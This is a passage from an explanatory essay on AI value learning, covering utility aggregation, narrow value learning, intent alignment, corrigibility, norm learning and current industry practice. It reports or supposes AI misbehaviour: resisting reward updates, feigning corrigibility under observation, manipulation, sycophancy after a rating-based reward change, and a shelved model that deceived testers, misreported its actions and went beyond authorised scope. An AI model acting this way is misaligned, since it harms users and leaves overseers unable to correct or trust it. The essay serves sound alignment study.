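Even if everyone had a complete and stable utility function, a machine acting for many people would have to combine them. Suppose Maya and her flatmate both meet the four conditions and have the holiday preferences described earlier, so that Cardiff is worth 1 to each of them, Bangkok 0.75 and Amsterdam 0. A machine can send one of them to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok. The total is 1.75 whoever goes to Cardiff. But we could multiply all the flatmate's numbers by 10 without changing any prediction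 about his choices. The total would then be 10.75 if he went to Cardiff and 8.5 if Maya did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people could share all their preferences, including those over lotteries, and still differ in how good they find the options. Both might prefer Cardiff to the alternatives, for example, but one might love it while the other considers it merely the least bad choice. No amount of data on their choices would reveal this difference without further assumptions.

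The best reply is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If every individual's preferences and society's meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions. This is a strong argument for adding up utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. We could put everyone on a scale from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, but that would be a choice to treat people's extremes as equal, and someone with mild feelings about everything would count as much as someone facing agony.

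Learning each person's values separately doesn't remove the need for this decision. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) represent rewards as a list with one entry for each value and learn how much weight each person gives to each entry. They use simulations of firefighters and of drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The method can show that one driver gives a value more weight, relative to their other values, than another driver does, but not whose journey matters more. It also needs the names of the relevant values in advance, and because it combines them in a weighted sum, it can't represent preferential gaps.

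Aggregation also gives people a reason to misrepresent what they want. If a machine gives more weight to stronger preferences, Maya's flatmate can gain by acting as if he wants Cardiff more than he does. To account for this, an observer would need a model of behaviour that includes people's attempts to influence the machine.

### Does the function have to describe anyone's mind?

Shah has suggested replacing the "true" utility function with a function whose maximisation would lead to the best possible future. Such a function need not resemble anything in a human mind. If one future is best, a function that gives it 1 and every other future 0 will do. Inconsistent choices don't matter on this approach, because there can be a best future for Maya even if her preferences among cars are circular. Preferential gaps also matter less. If several futures have no better alternative, the function can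 give the top score to any of them.

This keeps the goal of ambitious value learning but makes IRL less suited to reaching it. IRL can learn from behaviour because it assumes that people's wants influence what they do. If the function describes an ideal future rather than Maya's motives, we have no reason to expect her choices to follow it in the way the Boltzmann model says, or in any other known way. Someone would have to specify how her choices relate to the function. We would also still have to decide whether to ask Bob before or after his conversion, and how much weight to give Maya's flatmate.

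A more modest reply is that the function only has to be good enough. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* considers methods worth pursuing even if they would clearly miss the true function, supposing one exists, because they might find an adequate one. This standard helps most with gaps and with disagreement between people. A future without cancer would probably be better under any reasonable weighting of people and values, and by the standards of both Bobs. A machine could bring it about without resolving most of the disputes described here.

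Adequacy is a less helpful standard when a machine can influence people or when new concepts arise. A machine can make almost any future look adequate by changing the people who judge it, and a function that doesn't distinguish Maya's sister from an imitation of her may seem adequate until such imitations exist.

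## Would narrower goals or following people's intentions be a better aim?

Ambitious value learning requires a function that a machine could keep maximising even if nobody corrected it. Many of the difficulties described so far come from this requirement, because a machine that acts alone needs the right answer in advance for every situation it might meet or create. Some researchers have therefore proposed aims that require less inference and keep people involved.

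### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano contrasts two kinds of value learning. An ambitious learner would know his values well enough that it could keep pursuing his goals if he died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. A narrow learner learns the smaller goals someone is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones.

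Suppose Maya asks an assistant to book her an appointment at a sleep clinic on Tuesday. An ambitious learner would consider what she wants from her life as a whole. It might conclude that she would sleep better in a different job and start working towards that instead. A narrow learner in Christiano's sense would infer that she wants a Tuesday appointment that doesn't require a colleague to cover her shift. If she had forgotten a meeting that morning, it could remind her, because she would recognise the mistake at once. Christiano is satisfied if such systems do at least as well as a person and make changes that people would reliably consider improvements.

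Shah uses "narrow" differently. In *What is narrow value learning?*, he defines narrow value learning as producing behaviour that people want in a limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. In Maya's case, the domain might be booking appointments, which a system could learn to do by imitating a human secretary, without explicitly representing Maya's goals. It could also learn from Maya's comparisons of different bookings, and might then do better than the secretary, since people can often judge results that they couldn't achieve themselves.

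A commenter on Shah's post thought that imitation would count as narrow value learning on Shah's definition but not on Christiano's, which requires learning goals. Shah replied that he saw both definitions as describing the same thing, because a good enough imitator would have to learn such goals anyway. The definitions still differ in scope. A machine that learned that Maya wants to stay in control of her computers, and respected this in everything it did, would be narrow by Christiano's definition but quite general by Shah's. On Shah's definition, narrowness is a matter of degree, and a system that behaved well on all possible inputs would amount to ambitious value learning plus a way of putting it into practice.

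Most IRL research is narrow in Shah's sense. He says researchers use IRL instead of plain copying because they hope it will learn from fewer examples and generalise a little further. A reader added that IRL can also help when the system can't do everything the person does. Suppose the secretary books half of Maya's appointments through an online form and half by telephone, and the system can fill in forms but can't hold a conversation. If it copies the secretary, it will make a garbled phone call half the time. If it infers a reward instead, it can work out that the form must be acceptable, because the secretary uses it, and then use the form every time.

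### Trying to do what someone wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI system aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a later podcast interview (Filan, 2021), he called this intent alignment. The definition concerns what the system is trying to do, not how much it knows. If an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, it is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Learning of this preference would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

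An aligned system can therefore misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realise that H would mind one. It might even build an unaligned system by accident. But it must keep trying to understand H correctly. It also has to decide when to ask H a question, weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be, and it may make this decision badly.

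People also have many goals that they don't want anyone else to pursue for them. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an employer who wants her parents to be well looked after but doesn't intend her employee to do it. An assistant that correctly inferred all of Maya's goals and pursued every one of them would probably still annoy her.

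Christiano calls his definition of intent alignment "extremely imprecise". The word "trying" is hard to define because a system may not be trying to achieve the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but that doesn't mean people are trying to have as many descendants as possible. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic, and says nobody will be able to build a system that tries to do what H wants without a clearer account of what that means. Intent alignment therefore moves part of the work of inferring what people want from the designers to the machine, but someone still has to specify what the machine should infer.

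### Readiness to accept correction

Researchers first used "corrigibility" mainly for narrow behaviours such as respecting an off switch. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano uses it much more broadly, for a system that helps people find out whether they have built the right system and fix it if they haven't. Such a system also keeps people informed, helps them make better decisions and clarify their preferences, and leaves them in effective control of their resources.

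He thinks a machine could acquire these habits by attending to people's short-term preferences. Maya presumably wants a machine to stop when she presses the off button, so a machine that acts on her present preferences will stop. The machine in the off-switch game instead defers to her because it expects to learn something from her decision.

A rough model of Maya may be enough for this. A machine doesn't need to know how she weighs coffee against sleep to predict that she would object to a lie. Christiano argues that if the machine is considering a plan precisely because it would deceive her, her objection shouldn't be hard to predict. He also expects more capable systems to make better predictions of this kind, so developers should find out early whether the predictions work.

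Christiano's most distinctive claim is that small errors in a corrigible system tend to shrink. Suppose a machine has a slightly wrong estimate of what Maya wants and helps to design its successor. If it maximised that estimate, it would pass the error on. A corrigible machine takes into account that she would prefer a better estimate, even before it has one, so it designs a successor that keeps improving the estimate. Christiano describes this as a broad "basin of attraction" and compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam.

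He contrasts this with assistance games. If a machine lets Maya correct it only because it shares her long-term values, a slight difference between its version and hers could make them adversaries. He thinks such a difference is quite likely, because the machine's behavioural model will inevitably be wrong in some way.

The idea that a roughly corrigible system would tend to become more corrigible is reassuring only if the system is roughly corrigible to begin with. Yudkowsky worries that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano replies that corrigibility would influence how the system reasons, so it would not be a separate principle for the system to reinterpret. But he concedes that a system that has to learn corrigible reasoning can fail to learn it properly,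 and that corrigibility learned this way does not adequately protect against such failures.

Testing for it is also difficult. A system that accepts correction because its user wants it to may behave the same way throughout training as one that accepts correction because testers are watching. This is the same problem we had with Maya's two possible reasons for drinking tea, except that the motives in question are now the machine's.

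The researcher Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility a machine's only goal, because any other goal, even making the world good, could give it a reason to resist shutdown. In an interview with Wilbin, he said essentially no empirical work had followed from his theory. He was looking for people to develop benchmarks and do training runs.

### Learning what not to do

Shah has suggested that machines could learn human norms instead of human values. He separates learning what to do from learning what not to do. He argues that ordinary AI research will keep making progress on the first, and that catastrophes happen when a system hasn't learned the second. People rely on unwritten norms to know what not to do. For example, a cleaner's contract doesn't mention vases, but his employer still expects him not to break them on purpose.

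Machines could learn some norms with methods related to IRL. If Maya's carpet is clean, a robot can infer that people in her home don't walk on it in muddy shoes. Shah is hopeful about this partly because people already learn norms well, whereas they often can't say what their own values are. A norm also belongs to a group, so a machine can learn it without adding up everyone's utilities.

Norms also differ from a utility function in that they rule out some actions but leave many others open, so no single policy follows them best. On Shah's account, people would decide where society should go and use machines as tools to get there faster. If they later wanted a machine to pursue their values without supervision, they could first take time to work out what those values were. He claims only that this approach is easier than ambitious value learning, and leaves open whether it is easier than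 corrigibility.

Behaviour is also an imperfect source of norms. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz criticise IRL as a route to ethical machines because ethical judgements depend on norms that extend over time and on what would have happened otherwise. For example, if no visitor has ever opened Maya's diary, a machine can't tell whether they think opening it would be wrong or just aren't interested. And whether Maya may spend Friday at home can depend on a promise she made on Monday.

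Following norms too literally could also do harm. A robot that never entered a home uninvited would leave someone in a burning flat. Other norms work only because people have limited abilities. We generally let people say whatever they find interesting, but a machine far better at holding attention could use the same freedom to make something people could not stop watching.

New technology will also require new norms, perhaps faster than communities can develop them. In *Alignment is social*, a talk from August 2025, Hadfield argues that a fixed constitution is not enough and that AI should be aligned with norms that communities continue to develop. But a machine that keeps up with a community's norms will also adopt its bad ones. In most countries in 1850, for example, it would have helped keep women from voting.

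### What would these machines still have to infer?

| Aim | What the machine no longer has to infer | What it still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow value learning (Christiano) | What people want in the distant future or in cases where their intuitions conflict | The goal of the present task, the side effects people would mind and the errors they would recognise |
| Narrow value learning (Shah) | Anything about what people want outside the domain | Which behaviour people want inside it, and when a situation falls outside |
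| Intent alignment | A complete account of the user's values before it can act | What the user wants it to do, how sure it can be and when to ask |
| Corrigibility | The user's exact preferences | What the user would count as correction, deception and control |
| Norm following | Each person's values and how to weigh them against each other | Which norms apply, when there are exceptions and when the norms have changed |

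All five still require a behavioural model, even when the evidence is a direct instruction. Suppose Maya asks for an appointment on Tuesday the 14th, but the 14th is a Wednesday. The assistant has to work out whether she got the day or the date wrong. It initially considers Tuesday the 13th and Wednesday the 14th equally likely, and believes that people say "Tuesday the 14th" 4% of the time when they mean the 13th and 1% of the time when they mean Wednesday. It should therefore favour Tuesday by 4 to 1. If it swapped these error rates, it would favour Wednesday by the same odds. If it assumed that she never made mistakes, it could not explain her request.

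This is much less serious than the problem with midnight cake, because the assistant can ask Maya which day she meant and she will know the answer. Much of the appeal of narrower aims is that people can confirm mistakes of this kind as soon as someone points them out. But suppose Maya gives two clear instructions that conflict: on Sunday she tells the assistant to keep cake out of the house, and at midnight on Monday she tells it to order one. If the assistant asks her at midnight which one she means, she will just give the midnight answer. It can obey the latest instruction, assuming that she has changed her mind, or keep to the earlier one, assuming that she is giving in to temptation. Christiano doesn't specify in his definition which assumption is correct.

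So the assistant still needs normative assumptions, although a wrong one usually does less harm. If it makes the wrong choice about the cake, Maya can give it a clearer rule in the morning. An ambitious learner that made the same error might build it into a plan for the rest of her life.

But a limited task doesn't make a maximiser safe. Suppose a machine maximises whatever reward it currently infers from Maya's behaviour, and updates this reward as she gives it new tasks. If the current reward is for booking as many appointments as possible, the machine's best plan could include preventing the next update. Narrow value learning therefore also needs something like corrigibility, so that the machine treats its latest inference about what she wants as provisional.

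### Are narrow goals enough for long-term decisions?

Christiano raises this objection himself. A sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use them. Helping with one small task after another, such as arranging appointments, doesn't obviously add up to success in a long-term project such as designing a city well.

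He replies that some short-term goals are useful whatever people turn out to want in the long run. These goals include people staying in control of the machines, gaining resources, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. A machine could use all its abilities to pursue them and leave people to decide what the resources are for. It would need a robust concept of "meaningful control", but it wouldn't have to settle whether a larger population is better than a happier one.

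Narrow learning might also improve the way people deliberate. If city planners contradict themselves or forget a district they meant to include, they are failing at what they are trying to do at that moment. A machine could correct such mistakes without knowing what makes a city good. In the Arbital post, Christiano suggests that we could even define a good outcome as one people would judge good after extensive deliberation with this kind of help. He adds that people with capable assistants might form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, in which case helping with short-term goals would be enough.

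The reply about control is the most convincing of these, because people could apply it without first agreeing on what they want. Defining good outcomes by deliberation leads back to the two-stage proposal described earlier, and to Shah's worry that people may be wrong about how they ought to deliberate. Small steps can also add up to something that nobody would have chosen. Planners might approve a hundred changes to a city because each looked like an improvement, and end up with a city they would have rejected had they seen it at the start.

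In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah suggests that people need not look for a permanent solution straight away. They could work out how to handle systems ten times as intelligent as they are, then ask those systems to help with the problems that come next. He also expects AI systems to fail in lesser ways before any fails catastrophically, which would give researchers time to correct the causes. He is fairly sure that others would disagree, because they expect developers to patch the symptoms and redeploy the system. His plan also depends on the first systems giving honest help, so it postpones ambitious value learning but makes intent alignment more urgent.

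### What if the user is wrong, or wants to do harm?

An assistant that does what its user wants may do something the user will regret. Suppose Maya asks for a herbal sleeping remedy that is dangerous with her medication. An intent-aligned assistant should warn her, because she wants to sleep without poisoning herself. Such warnings work for factual mistakes, as long as the assistant knows more than the user and the user is willing to listen.

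Following people's intentions fails when a burglar asks for help planning a break-in, because understanding his intentions better would only make the assistant more useful to him. Christiano accepts that his definition of intent alignment leaves this problem out. He separates getting a system to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right, and thinks that many of the problems a broader definition would include are much less urgent and probably need different techniques. This division is reasonable, but it means a system needs more than intent alignment before it is safe to give to everyone. Norms and laws could supply some of the missing limits.

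Obedience also leaves open whose intention counts. If Maya shares the assistant with her flatmate, he may ask it to order a cake the same day she asks it to keep cake out of the house. A commenter on *Corrigibility* raised the harder case of a machine that enforces a treaty between two parties. If either party could correct the machine, the machine couldn't hold that party to the agreement. In reply, someone suggested that a court should be able to correct it, but acknowledged that people would then have to decide how to set up the court. Learning about intentions instead of values doesn't answer these questions, which also came up about adding together different people's utilities.

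### Telling help from manipulation

Christiano's corrigible machine is supposed to help people make better decisions, so it has to influence them. It could tell Maya that she sleeps an hour less on nights when she eats cake, or it could show her alarming articles about diabetes every evening until she was afraid to open the fridge. She might stop eating cake in either case, so her later behaviour doesn't show which kind of influence she would have accepted.

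Christiano thinks a machine could learn to recognise such cases. He argues that predicting whether a described plan would mislead someone is easy compared with inventing a deceptive plan. That seems plausible for lies, but the articles about diabetes might all be true. They would be manipulative because of how and why the machine selected them.

Another commenter on the same post proposed that a machine should go by what people would want if they knew everything relevant that it knows and it hadn't intentionally changed them. The commenter noted that some people want a machine to change them, for instance if they wish they were better at keeping to a diet. Maya might agree in advance to the alarming articles. Consent is therefore a useful test, but someone has to choose when to ask for it, and people may answer differently before and after the influence, as Bob did with his conspiracy theories.

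A machine might also manipulate people without planning to. If it looks for explanations that Maya will accept, it will tend to find persuasive ones, whether or not they are correct. The better it knows her preferences, the more easily it will find them. A corrigible system therefore needs some understanding of the difference between informing Maya and merely changing her mind, and no theorem or experiment discussed so far shows how to infer this difference from behaviour.

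### Would cautious systems lose to maximisers?

Shah's point about economic pressure applies here too, since people may abandon safe systems for more profitable ones. Christiano answers that a machine with narrow goals would not necessarily be at a significant disadvantage in ordinary competition, because it could pursue resources as cleverly as a maximiser and still leave them under its user's control. This is a fair reply about ability, but asking for permission takes time. A trading system that waits for a person's approval will miss opportunities that one that doesn't wait can take.

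In the interview with AI Impacts, Shah also questioned whether powerful systems will be maximisers. He expected training to produce a mixture of rules of thumb that tend to earn reward, rather than an objective and a separate intelligence that could serve any objective. When the interviewers asked why that would be safer, he said he didn't know that it was, but that it made him less confident in the classic arguments for danger. His view also weakens the case for ambitious value learning, because a perfect utility function is of limited use if nobody knows how to build a machine that maximises it.

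### What do AI companies do now?

Companies that develop language models already infer a kind of reward from human judgements. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these comparisons. As in T-REX, the Boltzmann formula links the scores to people's choices. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

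This is IRL in Jeon and colleagues' broad sense, since it treats a comparison as a choice that reveals a reward, but not in Ng and Russell's original sense, because people judge answers instead of demonstrating how to achieve a goal. The reward model learns which answers people approve of, and those may not be the answers that are good for them. In Shah's terms, the method is a form of narrow value learning, although the domain now includes almost anything someone might type.

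OpenAI described how this can go wrong in a May 2025 post. It had changed ChatGPT's training in several ways, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version was too eager to please, sometimes to the point of encouraging anger or impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A thumbs-up is good evidence that someone liked an answer, but to treat it as evidence that the answer helped them, a developer has to assume that people rarely like bad answers.

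Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. People wrote these documents rather than deriving them through IRL, but they are very different from the hand-written objectives that Russell warned about because they use ordinary words such as "harm" and "honest". A language model can interpret these words because it has learned how people use them from a vast amount of human writing. Developers can train a model on examples of the behaviour described, or have another model grade its answers against the text.

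The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec state an aim close to intent alignment. They rank instructions by authority, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of developers who build products with the model, then those of users. The model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and should not pursue goals beyond what these instructions imply. The ranking determines whose intentions take priority, but OpenAI chose it rather than inferring it from what people want.

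Anthropic's constitution combines several aims. Claude should consider both what people ask for and why. If someone asks it to fix one bug, it should point out others it notices but not necessarily fix them, which is very close to Christiano's example of a narrow goal. The constitution gives a high priority to not undermining human oversight, a limited form of corrigibility, but it also describes good values that Anthropic hopes Claude will hold as its own. Anthropic intends the priority on oversight and the good values to each be a safeguard in case training fails to instil the other. This combination is more ambitious than following a user's intentions, but neither company's document is an attempt to specify a complete utility function for a machine to maximise.

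### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Intent alignment is not a solved problem either. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model would also rely on external tools when this was unsafe.

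In Maya's case, a comparable failure would be an assistant that found the clinic full on Tuesday, cancelled a stranger's appointment to make room for hers, and told her that a place had become free. It would have understood her goal but misunderstood or disregarded what she had permitted it to do. Under Christiano's definition, it would be misaligned only if it had disregarded her wishes, and the test results OpenAI has described don't settle whether GPT-6.1 Astra misunderstood what it was permitted to do or disregarded it. The inaccurate reports are a clearer failure of corrigibility, since people can't correct actions they don't know about.

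Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* also reports an improvement: the model was less likely to stop before completing a task. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping a system within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. This gives some support to the worry that cautious systems will lose out, because customers want the persistence that can take a system beyond its instructions. OpenAI still gave up the planned launch and said it would investigate the cause of the decline. The tests also revealed the deception before the public could use the model, as Shah expected would happen with early failures. But they don't show how often a model successfully deceives its testers.
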